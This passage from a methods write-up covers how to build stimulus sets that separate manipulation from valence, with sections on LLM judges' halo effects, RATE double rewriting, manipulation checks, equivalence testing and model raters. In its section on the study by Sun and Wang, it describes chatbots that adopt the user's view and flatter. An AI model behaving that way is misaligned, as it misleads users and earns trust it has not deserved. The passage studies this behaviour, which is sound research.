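Psychologists call this kind of error a halo effect, where a general impression influences ratings of separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested for it in 12 language models that scored several qualities of student essays. After a statistical model accounted for differences between the essays and in the judges' severity, the errors that remained in each judge's scores were still correlated across qualities. The correlation averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. It is uncertain whether human raters do better,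 because estimates of the effect in the same people ranged from 0 to 0.26 when the analysis covered only humans and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also covered the models.

To illustrate the effect of a halo, suppose half of a generator's manipulative answers are hostile and half are polite, but both halves are equally manipulative. The judge's scores are normally distributed within each group with a standard deviation of 10, and they average 75 for the hostile answers and 65 for the polite ones.

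| Minimum score | Hostile answers kept | Polite answers kept | Hostile share of the kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99% | 93% | 52% |
| 70 | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| 80 | 31% | 7% | 82% |

The surviving texts become more hostile as the filter gets stricter. A researcher with a crossed set might refill the polite cell until it is as large as the hostile one, but the polite cell would then contain the stronger manipulation, because a polite answer must be unusually manipulative to pass the filter despite its 10-point handicap.

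Geng and colleagues tested part of this route. They had kept only answers that scored below 30 or above 70 on a 100-point scale. Tightening the limits to 10 and 90 hardly changed how the trait directions related to each other (a correlation of 0.978 with the original pattern over 112 traits). But every text in the test had already passed the first filter, so the test could not show that filter's effect. People who read a sample of the kept answers placed 79% at the intended end of the scale and 6% at the opposite end, and found 15% ambiguous, but they did not rate valence.

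Using several judges helps only if their errors differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that judge models' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Averaging such judges would not remove their shared reliance on length, or any tendency they share to equate nastiness with manipulation.

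### Rewriting every text twice

The most developed method for dealing with unwanted changes in rewrites comes from research on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, wanted to measure how much a single attribute of an answer, such as its sentiment or length, changes the score. If they had compared existing texts, they would have met the usual confounds. If they had compared each text with one rewrite, the difference would have included everything else the generator changed. They therefore rewrote each text twice and compared the two rewrites:

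1. The researcher takes a text that has the attribute, such as a positive movie review.
2. The generator makes it negative, with an instruction to change nothing else.
3. The generator makes the result positive again, with the same instruction.
4. The researcher subtracts the score of the negative rewrite from the score of the positive one and ignores the original.

For a text that starts without the attribute, the two rewrites come in the opposite order, and the subtraction is still positive minus negative. If R is the score, the estimates for a single text are

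attribute present at the start: R(second rewrite) - R(first rewrite)

attribute absent at the start: R(first rewrite) - R(second rewrite)

The average over all texts estimates the effect of the attribute. The method works because the generator has processed both texts in each comparison, so if it always tidies the grammar, both texts have tidy grammar.

Reber and colleagues proved that the estimate is correct on average under two main assumptions. They divide the features of a text into the target attribute W, other features Z that rewriting never changes, and other features ξ (xi) that rewriting may change. The first assumption is that the new values of ξ come from the same distribution whichever way the generator is changing W. For example, it must be equally likely to fix typos when making a review positive and when making it negative. The second is additivity, which means the score is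 the sum of one part that depends on W and Z and another that depends on ξ. A typo must therefore lower the score of a positive review by as much as it lowers the score of a negative one.

The proof starts from the second assumption, which makes the score of any rewrite f(W, Z) + g(ξ). Under the first assumption, g(ξ) has the same average in both rewrites, so it cancels on average when one score is subtracted from the other, leaving f(1, Z) - f(0, Z), the effect of the attribute alone. The theorem also requires bounded scores and independently sampled texts. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient for the method to work, but don't claim that every generator satisfies them.

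### Two tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a movie review starts with a vowel, because they could be confident that this has no real effect on a reward model's score. They then added typos to some words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. GPT-4o, which did the rewriting, corrected typos without being asked.

One review that started with a vowel and had typos scored -7.6. Its first rewrite, which started with a consonant and had no typos, scored -5.6, and so did the second rewrite, which started with a vowel again. For this review, the single-rewrite estimate of the vowel's effect is -2.0, while the double-rewrite estimate is correctly 0. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate and the plain comparison of originals both became more negative as the share of misspelled words increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed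 near zero.

The second test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and used length as the attribute. The true effect should again be close to zero, provided that length and sentiment were not strongly related in the classifier's own training data. The team built 11 datasets of about 9,000 reviews each. The correlation between length and sentiment increased from the first dataset, where half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long, to the last, where all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. The plain comparison followed this correlation closely. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate became gradually more negative as the correlation increased, while the double-rewrite estimate did not change.

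The second test also directly measures a valence leak, because a sentiment score is a rough measure of valence. GPT-4o could make reviews longer or shorter without making them much more positive or negative. But manipulation is a harder case because it is blameworthy and length is not. The typo test is even less like the manipulation case, because the generator fixed typos in both directions, as the first assumption requires. Neither experiment deliberately introduced an error that depended on the direction of the rewrite.

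### When the text has no sentiment to change

Some rewrites failed because the attribute did not apply to the text. One chatbot answer in the data asked whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or into perfect squares. The question is neutral, but the dataset labels forced it into the negative group. After the generator rewrote it as positive and then as negative again, the clothes were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square."

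In other examples from Reber and colleagues, the generator changed facts in order to change sentiment. It turned a list of popular vegetables into a list of unpopular ones, and a list of what a criminal justice degree enables people to do into a list of what it does not. When a chatbot had said that it did not understand the term "task rabbit," the positive rewrite confidently explained it. Reber and colleagues recommend reading the rewrites and using only datasets in which the attribute clearly applies.

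The same can happen in a crossed set. "The last bus leaves at ten" expresses no feeling, so a generator that has to make it unpleasant must add a target for the unpleasantness, such as the bus, the weather or the hearer. The instruction should therefore name the target, to avoid the mismatch in the car-borrowing scene above. A trait can also fail to apply to a remark. If a remark asks for nothing, the hearer has nothing to refuse, so a generator told to make it manipulative by presenting refusal as disloyal would first have to add a request.

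### Shifts that depend on the direction of the rewrite

Double rewriting removes changes that the generator makes in both directions. It may not remove a valence leak, because the generator may add hostility when it writes manipulation and kindness when it writes honesty.

Suppose the original texts are neutral, with a valence of 0. Every rewrite adds 0.4 because the generator tends to produce pleasant wording. Rewriting toward manipulation also subtracts 0.5, and rewriting toward honesty adds 0.5. As in Reber and colleagues' model, the shifts from a second rewrite replace those from the first instead of adding to them. Every manipulative rewrite then has a valence of 0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1, and every honest one has a valence of 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9.

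| Original | Valence of original | Valence of first rewrite | Valence of second rewrite | Gap with single rewriting | Gap with double rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | -0.1 (manipulative) | 0.9 (honest) | -0.1 | -1.0 |
| Manipulative | 0 | 0.9 (honest) | -0.1 (manipulative) | -0.9 | -1.0 |

Each gap is the manipulative score minus the honest score. With single rewriting, a researcher who starts from honest texts would find a gap of -0.1 and might consider the set balanced, while one who starts from manipulative texts would find -0.9, though both use the same generator with the same fault. Double rewriting gives -1.0 from either starting point. It removes the common shift of 0.4 but keeps the whole difference between -0.5 and +0.5, so it shows the leak without removing it. If only the common shift existed, single rewriting would give +0.4 or -0.4, depending on the starting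 point, and double rewriting would give 0.

The double rewrites would be worse stimuli than some alternatives. If half of the originals were honest and half manipulative, pairing each original with its single rewrite would give an average gap of -0.5, half as large as that of the double rewrites. This requires neutral originals of both kinds, and neutral examples of manipulation are hard to find.

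In the notation used above, where warm texts have v = +1 and curt ones have v = -1, the activation difference between the double rewrites is

2A + (-0.1 - 0.9)V + (-0.1 + 0.9)I = 2A - V + 0.8I

The term -V comes from the leak, while 0.8I comes from the common shift and would remain without a leak. RATE needs its second assumption because of the 0.8I term. A drift toward pleasantness cancels completely only if I is zero, meaning that pleasantness has the same effect on the activations of manipulative and honest texts.

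A researcher can measure the two kinds of shift by comparing each original with its second rewrite, which has the same trait. Reber and colleagues used this comparison to show that rewriting changes more than its target: texts returned to their original sentiment did not return to their original scores. In the example, honest texts score 0.9 higher after the second rewrite, and manipulative texts score 0.1 lower. The common shift is half the sum of these changes, 0.4. The shift toward manipulation is half their difference, manipulative minus honest, which is -0.5.

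*Compared to What?* (2026) proposes another baseline, a rewrite that changes the surface of a text but not its meaning. Models may react to any edit, so the effect of a targeted edit is informative only if it exceeds the effect of such a rewrite. Here, a plain paraphrase of a neutral original would have a valence of 0.4. The manipulative rewrites are 0.5 below that baseline and the honest ones 0.5 above it.

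These calculations fail if shifts accumulate, as they would if each rewrite made a text friendlier. Typo correction does not accumulate, because a typo can be corrected only once. With accumulation, the honest original would go from 0 to -0.1 to 0.8, and the manipulative one from 0 to 0.9 to 0.8. Double rewriting would then give gaps of -0.9 and -0.1, which are the gaps from single rewriting in reverse order. A second round trip can show whether shifts accumulate, because valence would rise by another 0.8 if they do and stay the same if they do not.

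Even a correct estimate of -1.0 does not show what causes the gap. Readers may dislike an appeal to loyalty however gently the speaker phrases it, in which case some of the gap comes from the act rather than the generator. Comparing the result with carefully matched sentences written by people can help separate the two causes.

### Remedies and the faults they introduce

The most direct remedy is to write the act first, then set the tone of every version in a separate rewrite. All four cells need this rewrite, including those that already sound right, so that each goes through the same number of rewrites. If it removed 80% of the gap, for example, a gap of -1.0 would shrink to -0.2. But the rewrite may also soften the act, turning an appeal to love into an ordinary plea. *VoirDire* (2026) limited the length of its rewrites and required them to share words with the original, but changing a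 few words can meet such limits and still remove the act.

Adding warmth may be especially risky when the trait is flattery. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained for warmth gave more wrong answers, and that the increase was about twice as large when the user had stated a belief as on the original questions. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) attributes much of the decline to the choice of training conversations rather than to warmth, because much of it also appeared when models were trained on the same conversations without warm rewriting. Both studies trained models rather than editing single texts, but they still give a reason to check whether a warm rewrite of an accurate judgment has become more flattering.

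Researchers can also vary the order of the edits, setting the trait first in half of the families and the tone first in the other half. This shows which edit disturbs the other, but it is a poor way to produce the final set. If the gap is -0.2 when the tone edit comes last and -1.0 when the trait edit comes last, a set split evenly between the two orders has an average gap of -0.6. It is better to try both orders on a small sample and then use the one that balances valence and preserves the act. All four versions of a scene must use the same order, or the order will become a confound.

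Using several generators reduces the influence of any one model's habits, but it doesn't remove a bias they share. If three generators have gaps of -0.6, -1.0 and -1.4, the average is still -1.0. Abdulhai and colleagues' results suggest that shared bias is a realistic concern, since models from three companies moved essays in the same direction. Testing several generators to find the one with the smallest leak is more useful than averaging over them. If different models write different cells of a family, the writer's style would also reveal the trait.

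People can correct tone more selectively, and the students in Abdulhai and colleagues' study barely changed the emotional wording of their essays. But those students were revising their own arguments, not trying to make a manipulator and an honest speaker equally pleasant. Human editors also know how manipulators are expected to sound, and may bring back the hostility they were hired to remove. Showing the editor only the opening sentence, as with the generator, prevents this. When the tone runs through the whole text, the editor will see the act, so a second person should compare the edits across cells. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) also recommends human annotation, because a prompt to change only the anger in a text may change other things.

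The last resort is to discard whole families in which the manipulative and honest versions differ too much in valence. This keeps the four cells equal in size, but it can be very wasteful. If the valence gaps are normally distributed with a mean of -1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the researcher keeps only families with a gap between -0.25 and 0.25, just 6% qualify, or about 12 out of 200. These families are also likely to be unusual, because the scenes in which manipulation sounds no worse than honesty may be those in which it is mildest.

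The surviving families may also be less balanced than they look. Their average rated gap is about -0.08, but ratings contain random error, and the researcher has selected families whose errors made them look balanced. If half of the variance in the rated gaps is error, the average true gap among the survivors is about -0.54. Ratings from new raters who had no part in the selection would show the difference.

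## Checking with human raters that valence is balanced

Only readers can tell whether the manipulative versions of a scene sound as pleasant as the honest ones, though a program can confirm that all four versions have the same length. Psychologists call such a rating study a manipulation check, where "manipulation" means the experimenter's change, not the trait. Han and Lee (2024), in *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*, distinguish two jobs for such a check, and a crossed set needs both. If researchers use a video to make people anxious, the check should show that anxiety rose, and it can also show that the video did not change anything else, such as fear.

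### Four questions for four groups of raters

The study asks a separate question about the trait and about each kind of valence. For Dana's request that Omar work on Saturday, raters could answer these questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

- *Trait:* "How strongly does Dana suggest that refusing would be disloyal?"
- *Tone valence:* "How unpleasant or pleasant is Dana's wording?"
- *Outcome valence:* "How bad or good is the likely result for Omar?"
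- *Moral valence:* "How wrong or right is it for Dana to ask in this way?"

The first question names the act, because "How manipulative is Dana?" would ask for blame as well as description.

Each rater answers only one question, because someone who has just noticed a hint about disloyalty will probably find the wording less pleasant too, which is the halo effect again. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* warns that a measure taken during an experiment can change what participants think and do next, and suggests validating the materials in a separate pilot study. This is easy with a crossed set, since the raters have no contact with the language model under study.

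Tone can still affect answers to other questions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a person and a language model rated how collaboratively chatbots framed their arguments. The model marked chatbots down for moralizing, while the person tended to score them higher even when they moralized, generally because they were not openly hostile. "Collaborative" can be read either way, so a question about a specific act would be less ambiguous.

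Each rater should see only one version of each family. A person who reads both "A loyal member of staff would be there" and "A senior member of staff will be away" can guess what the study is about and may start comparing the versions. The researcher therefore makes four lists and gives each rater one. The first list uses the warm manipulative version of the first family, the curt manipulative version of the second, the warm honest version of the third and the curt honest version of the fourth, then repeats the cycle. Each subsequent list shifts every family to the next cell in the cycle. With 60 families, every list has 60 texts, 15 from each cell. If the raters who receive one list are unusually generous, they raise the scores of all four cells equally.

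Four lists and four questions make 16 groups. With ten people in each group, the study needs 160 raters and collects ten ratings of every text on every question. A program shuffles the texts separately for each rater so that tiredness does not always affect the same ones. The researcher also adds a few attention checks, which are items with an instruction to choose a particular number, and decides before the study how many of them a person may miss.

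The report of the study should include how well the raters agreed. Agreement on subjective questions is often low. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three volunteers scored work that people had produced with the help of language models, and the average correlation between two volunteers was 0.387 for images, 0.280 for outreach messages and 0.226 for acronyms. An average over several raters is more dependable than one rater. If the correlation between two raters is r, a standard formula puts the reliability of an average over k raters at

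kr / (1 + (k - 1)r)

If a single rater's reliability is r = 0.28, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.54 for the average of three raters and 0.80 for the average of ten. But the formula accounts only for random error, and raters can also share a bias. Ten raters could all mark down the wording because they disapprove of the act it describes, and their ratings would agree closely without measuring the valence of the wording alone.

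### What each factor should change

Each factor should change only its own rating. The averages in this table are invented to show what a researcher might find in a set that crosses manipulation with tone.

| Cell | Trait | Tone | Outcome | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative, warm | 5.90 | 5.44 | 4.00 | 3.10 |
| Manipulative, curt | 6.10 | 2.44 | 3.90 | 2.70 |
| Honest, warm | 1.80 | 5.56 | 4.10 | 5.40 |
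| Honest, curt | 2.00 | 2.56 | 4.00 | 4.60 |

The trait changes the trait rating by 4.1 points, and tone changes the tone rating by 3.0. If raters had ignored the texts and clicked near the middle of the scale, these gaps would have been small too, and any set would have looked balanced. Since raters clearly distinguished warm texts from curt ones, they could also have picked up a large tone difference between manipulation and honesty, but their ratings differ by only 0.12.

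The moral ratings are not balanced. Raters judge the honest versions 2.1 points better, which is expected because the set crosses manipulation only with tone. The researcher should report this gap and either limit the claim or build the second set described earlier, in which moral valence varies separately.

The researcher should also check the tone gap within each row of the design, because two opposite errors can cancel. Suppose the warm manipulative versions sound sarcastic and are rated 0.6 points lower, while the curt ones are a little too soft and are rated 0.6 points higher. These errors don't change the average gap between manipulation and honesty or the estimated trait effect. But tone varies less in the manipulative versions than in the honest ones, and this would appear in the activations as an interaction.

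Readers may also infer things the text never mentions. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give the example that calling a country "a democracy" in a survey changes where people think the country is. Similarly, a curt opening may lead readers to think that Dana and Omar have quarreled before. If this seems likely, another group of raters can judge how well the two get along.

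### Why a non-significant difference does not show balance

Researchers usually argue that two sets of texts match by testing the difference between them and reporting that it was not significant. A significance test calculates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance if the true difference were zero, and researchers usually call the result significant when that probability is below 5%. A small or noisy study usually misses this threshold even when the texts do differ, so collecting less data makes it easier to report a match. With 20 families and a standard deviation of 0.9, for example, a true gap of 0.3 points would be non-significant about 70% of the time.

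The mistake is common. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, examined 86 *Brain & Language* articles that described exactly known properties of their stimuli or participants, such as word length. In 58 of them, the researchers ran significance tests on those properties, and in 47 of those 58 they treated a non-significant result as proof of a match.

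An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the gap is negligible. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would still be harmless, and then tries to rule out anything larger. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains a version called two one-sided tests. The null hypothesis of the first test is that the true gap is at or above the upper margin, and that of the second is that it is at or below the lower margin. If the researcher can reject both at the 5% level, they can treat the gap as negligible. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the margins.

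The tone gap for each family is the average rating of its two honest versions minus that of its two manipulative ones. Suppose that the average gap over 60 families is 0.12, the standard deviation of the gaps is 0.9, and the margin is 0.3. The calculation has three steps:

1. The standard error, which measures how uncertain the average is, equals 0.9/√60 = 0.116.
2. For 60 families, the 90% interval extends 1.67 standard errors to each side of the average, or 0.19.
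3. The interval therefore runs from about -0.07 to 0.31.

The interval's upper end is just above 0.3, so the study has not shown balance. An ordinary test would have found no significant difference (p = 0.31), and many researchers would have stopped there. With 120 families and the same average and standard deviation, the standard error would fall to 0.082 and the interval would run from about -0.02 to 0.26, so the researcher could claim balance within the margin. With 400 families, the interval would be about 0.05 to 0.19. The gap would then differ significantly from zero but still be too small to matter.

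Lakens also gives a formula for choosing the sample size. With a margin of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.9, about 78 families give an 80% chance of showing balance if the true gap is exactly zero. Texts written by a language model will seldom be that well balanced. If the true gap is 0.12, an 80% chance requires about 155 families.

### Choosing the margin

No single margin suits every study. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, advise researchers to state their margin prominently and justify it. A loose margin makes the test easy to pass. *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions* declared four versions of a test parallel in response time with a margin of 0.6 standard deviations. In the example above, that margin would be 0.54 points, and the 60 families would have passed comfortably.

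For a crossed set, a reasonable margin is a tenth of the intended tone gap, or 0.3 points here, since the warm and curt versions differ by 3.0. If activations change in proportion to the ratings, a tone difference of 3.0 points shifts a difference in activations by 2V, so a leak of 0.3 points shifts it by 0.2V. The difference between manipulation and honesty is then 2A - 0.2V instead of 2A. Even if V is three times as long as A and at right angles to it, the resulting direction has a cosine of 0.96 with A. The directions for two unrelated traits with this leak would have a spurious cosine of 0.08 with each other, compared with 0.90 for the uncrossed contrast. But if V were ten times as long as A, the cosine with A would fall to 0.71, and the margin would have to be much smaller.

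Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This would work poorly for a crossed set, because the amount of contamination the direction can tolerate doesn't depend on the researcher's resources. A researcher with few families could then accept a large valence imbalance.

Sassenhagen and Alday have a more basic objection to running significance tests on stimuli. These tests are used to draw conclusions about a wider population, but a researcher who wants to know whether the chosen words are equally long can just measure them. Sassenhagen and Alday recommend reporting the means and spreads, matching the stimuli as well as possible, and including the remaining differences in the final analysis. This is right for token counts, which have no error, but ratings do have error, so the true difference in valence is uncertain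 even for a fixed set of texts.

Still, the objection affects what the interval means. The standard deviation of 0.9 combines rating error with real differences between scenes, so the interval describes the gap across all the scenes the same method might produce, which is the relevant gap for someone who plans to keep generating texts. For a direction computed from these 60 families alone, only the rating error matters. If rating error accounts for half of the variance, the interval shrinks to about -0.02 to 0.26, which is inside the margin. Before seeing the ratings, the researcher should decide which of the two claims to make.

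### Fresh raters for selected families

New raters need to rate the families chosen for their balanced ratings again, because some looked balanced only by luck. Extreme or lucky scores tend to be closer to the average on a second rating, an effect called regression to the mean.

*The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* shows how convincing the resulting illusion can be. People rated 280 faces and rated them again 30 minutes later, without being shown any group ratings. The researchers then applied a published method for measuring conformity, which tests whether people move their ratings toward those of a group, and found a strong conformity effect. In an illustration from *Regressive research*, the lowest quarter of cases on one measure averaged 1.28 standard deviations below the mean on that measure but only 0.35 below it on a second, related one.

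The size of the problem depends on reliability, the share of the variance in the ratings that is not error. For normally distributed gaps and errors,

expected true gap = average gap + reliability × (rated gap - average gap)

For the 12 families that survived selection in the earlier example, a reliability of 0.5 gives a true gap of 1.0 + 0.5 × (0.08 - 1.0) = 0.54. That is nearly twice the margin, yet an equivalence test on the old ratings would pass easily, with an interval from about 0.01 to 0.14.

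New raters remove this bias because their errors are unrelated to the selection. A researcher who can recruit people only once can divide them at random, select families with one half and test the selected families with the other. If the set fails the check and the researcher revises some families, new raters need to rate both the revised and the unchanged texts. Otherwise, each round of revision gives the set another chance to pass by luck.

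### Agreement and praise in a chatbot experiment

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) independently varied a chatbot's tone and whether it changed its position to match the user's, and asked people whether they noticed. Participants discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots, all based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The adaptive chatbots asked for the user's opinion and then argued for it, while the consistent ones kept presenting advantages and disadvantages. Each kind had a complimentary version, instructed to be warm and offer praise, and a neutral version, instructed to avoid praise and emotion. Sun and Wang left out a hostile tone because it does not fit flattery and commercial chatbots are designed to avoid it, so tone ranges only from pleasant to neutral.

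In the first of two pretests, 101 people gave their views on four possible topics. Opinion was most evenly divided on self-driving cars, with 45% positive, 40% negative and 15% neutral. By comparison, 70% were positive about climate change as a topic and 65% were negative about social media. An even division matters because an adaptive chatbot takes the user's side. If most users had been hostile to the topic, the adaptive chatbots would mostly have produced negative text.

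In the second pretest, 98 people rated the chatbots on seven-point scales. Three statements measured the trait, including one about whether the chatbot seemed to adjust its opinions to match the user's. Six adjectives measured tone: encouraging, affirmative, warm, friendly, complimentary and polite. Each factor clearly changed the ratings meant to measure it. For the main study, Sun and Wang recruited 250 people and kept the 224 who finished the conversation and passed the quality checks, including an instruction to select "Strongly Agree." They reported that both factors again had their intended effects.

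The printed numbers do not support this equally well. An F value measures the size of a difference relative to its uncertainty. For two groups, it is roughly the squared difference between the means divided by the sum of the squared standard errors. For tone in the main study, this gives 0.16² / (0.11² + 0.11²) = 1.1.

| Rating | Means | Standard errors | Printed F | Recalculated F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
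| Trait, pretest | 4.03 and 3.21 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 13.06 | 14.0 |
| Tone, pretest | 5.22 and 4.52 | 0.17 and 0.18 | 8.31 | 8.0 |
| Trait, main study | 4.58 and 4.01 | 0.13 and 0.13 | 4.53 | 9.6 |
| Tone, main study | 4.97 and 4.81 | 0.11 and 0.11 | 6.39 | 1.1 |

The pretest values agree fairly well, but the main-study values do not. Rounding is too small to explain the discrepancy, and swapping the two F values would not fix it. The shortcut is inexact because the analysis also adjusted for three background measures, such as familiarity with language models. But it comes close to other results from the same analysis, so at least one of the printed numbers is probably wrong. If the means and standard errors are right, the tone check failed (p ≈ 0.30).

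Even if the printed F is right, people rated the complimentary chatbot only 0.16 points more complimentary than the neutral one on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.70 points in the pretest. A tenth of the 0.16-point gap would be 0.016 points, which is too small for any realistic study to test.

The main finding was an interaction in how authentic the chatbots seemed:

| | Consistent | Adaptive |
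|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Adapting made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic, and authenticity predicted trust. Some participants compared the complimentary, adaptive chatbot to a yes-man. Sun and Wang warn that a neutral chatbot that quietly adopts its user's views could win more trust than it deserves. The interaction is significant (F = 4.58, p = 0.033) and can be reproduced from the means and standard errors. But the evidence for each of the two differences behind it is weak. The printed standard errors give p-values of about 0.09 and 0.19, though Sun and Wang describe the first difference as significant. The average authenticity score for all participants is also 4.25, which is higher than all four group means, and this mismatch is unexplained.

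Several features of the materials also make the interaction hard to interpret. Sun and Wang acknowledge that their tone factor mixes neutrality with formality. They instructed the neutral chatbot to use concise, structured language suitable for professionals, and the complimentary one to be conversational. They argue that real chatbots combine these qualities too, and propose that future studies measure formality, warmth and praise separately. Until a study does, informality could explain the interaction as easily as praise.

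A second problem is that the two factors overlap. The complimentary prompt offered "You're absolutely right!" as a sample phrase, which expresses agreement and so belongs to the trait. The tone scale includes "affirmative," which also describes a chatbot that takes the user's side. Sun and Wang report how each factor changed the rating meant to measure it. They don't report whether adapting made a chatbot seem warmer or whether praise made it seem more adaptive, which would have shown how much the factors overlap.

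### A planned separation that failed

Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, did check for a separation and found none. The study used images instead of texts. Zhou wanted to find a direction for fear inside a model that processes both images and text, and planned to use sad images as a comparison. Fear and sadness are both unpleasant, but fear should be more agitated, so comparing them would vary arousal while holding valence roughly equal.

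The images came from FindingEmo, a public collection in which 655 people labeled each scene's emotion and rated its valence from -3 to +3 and its arousal from 0 to 6. Zhou removed images of damaged buildings or disasters because the direction was meant for a later test on earthquake damage. The ratings for the remaining 1,766 images were as follows.

| Emotion | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | +2.30 | 3.18 |
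| Neutral | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Sadness | -2.16 | 3.75 |
| Fear | -1.82 | 3.41 |

The fearful images were rated slightly less agitated than the sad ones (p = 0.006), although the plan was for them to be more agitated. The two groups also differed more in valence (a standardized difference of 0.44), which should have been nearly equal, than in arousal (0.20). Zhou concluded that arousal could not explain any later difference between fear and sadness. Removing disaster scenes may have contributed to these mismatches, since it eliminated 45% of the fearful images and 41% of the sad ones, but Zhou does not give the ratings from before the screening.

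The failure limits what we can conclude from the main result. Steering the model along the fear direction raised the share of unsafe buildings it recognized as unsafe from 27.0% to 75.7%, while a happiness direction and random directions had no significant effect. Steering along the sadness direction might have shown whether any unpleasant emotion would do the same, but Zhou found no usable steering strength for it. The effect could therefore come from fear specifically or from negative valence in general. The planned contrast had seemed sound based on the labels "fear" and "sadness", but ratings already in the collection contradicted it.

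### Whether models can replace human raters

A language model can rate thousands of texts in an hour and costs much less than 160 people. *Rating the Pitch* found that models often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025), three GPT models rated metaphors, and their ratings correlated strongly with human ones. The models' familiarity ratings also predicted people's reading responses about as well as human ratings did.

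But a high correlation with human ratings is not enough for a balance check, because a correlation stays the same when one set of ratings is shifted or stretched, as *Machine individuality* (2026) notes. Suppose each of a model's ratings is halfway between the human rating and the middle of the scale. The correlation is 1, but a tone gap of 0.4 points in the human ratings appears as 0.2 in the model's and falls within a margin of 0.3. Setting the margin at a tenth of the tone gap in the model's own ratings would correct for this, because the margin would then be halved too.

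That correction isn't available when the model's error depends on what the text is about. The GPT models rated familiar metaphors lower than people did, which set them further apart from literal language. In *Value Entanglement*, people's moral and grammatical ratings of the same sentences were nearly uncorrelated (r = 0.05), but models rated sentences with worse grammar as morally worse. The model judge in *Rating the Pitch* scored work produced with GPT models 0.33 points higher than people did, and work produced with Claude models 0.16 points higher. If one of these model families had written the manipulative texts and the other the honest ones, that judge would have scored the two sets 0.17 points apart even if people had rated them equally.

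The clearest evidence of an error that depends on content comes from *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026), which compares how models and people explain a whistleblower's behavior. A doctor named Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. Bauer either tells nobody or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. Raters judge on a six-point scale how far Bauer acted from duty, concern for others, self-interest or a wish to harm. The human ratings came from 867 participants in two earlier studies.

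Google's Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models gave kinder explanations than people did. The table shows each model's rating minus the human rating when Bauer reported the fraud.

| Motive | Gemma 4 12B | Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | +0.87 to +1.16 | +0.59 to +1.59 |
| Duty, report to newspaper | +1.36 | +0.47 to +1.21 |
| Self-interest | -0.87 to -1.24 | -0.10 to -1.46 |
| Wish to harm | -0.47 to -0.97 | -0.08 to -1.71 |

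These differences are up to several times the margin of 0.3, although the scales are not identical. The error also changed direction with the conduct being judged. When Bauer stayed silent, Gemma rated every motive lower than people did, including duty (by 0.37) and concern for others (by 0.85). Unlike general leniency, such an error would not cancel out of a comparison between cells, so it could make the approved cells of a moral set look better than people find them. However, Wu and Shi measured motives rather than pleasantness of wording, so a model might still do well on the tone question.

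The difference was larger when nobody suggested possible motives. In an earlier study with a similar story about an insurance company, 201 people explained the employee's behavior in their own words, and between 8.5 and 16.3% mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues, depending on what the employee did. At most 1% of Gemma's answers did. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's share rose to 55–93%. An irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair left it between 0 and 7%. Gemma could therefore recognize malice, but the story had to give an explicit reason for it.

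Models did much better on texts that state the motive outright. To train probes for the four motives, Wu and Shi wrote 70 everyday events in four versions each. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. Every version mentions that the tenant has a larger flat, that the dog is alone all day and that the two men have argued about noise. Only the last sentence differs: Tom believes in following rules, worries about the dog, wants the larger flat or wants to get the tenant into trouble. The background supports all four motives, so neither the facts nor the action shows which one the text will give.

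Five model raters scored the 280 texts without seeing the labels. On the six-point scale, the intended motive averaged between 5.4 and 6.0 and the other three between 1.1 and 1.4. Four of the five raters were the same model, GPT-5.6, at different reasoning settings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate models. Later, three human volunteers chose the motive of each text from a list, and 98% of their 560 judgments matched the label. Model raters therefore work well for checking whether an explicit act is present, but they differ from people on the subtler question of how a text comes across.

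This corpus is matched but not crossed, because two of its motives are always good and two are always bad. Wu and Shi steered Gemma from its average activation for duty toward its average activation for a wish to harm, until its harm ratings reached the human level. Its self-interest ratings, which had been 0.89 points below the human level, also rose almost to that level. Wu and Shi say the shifts affected ratings according to valence rather than motive. That is consistent with a direction built from motives that differ in valence, but valence cannot fully explain the result, because the same shift also raised the ratings for concern for others.

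They also compared the ratings with their probes' readings of the model's activations. The ratings were higher than the probe readings for duty and concern for others, but did not differ reliably from them for self-interest and a wish to harm. The activations apparently did not contain a harsher judgment that a better question could bring out, although the probes may have missed part of what the model represented.

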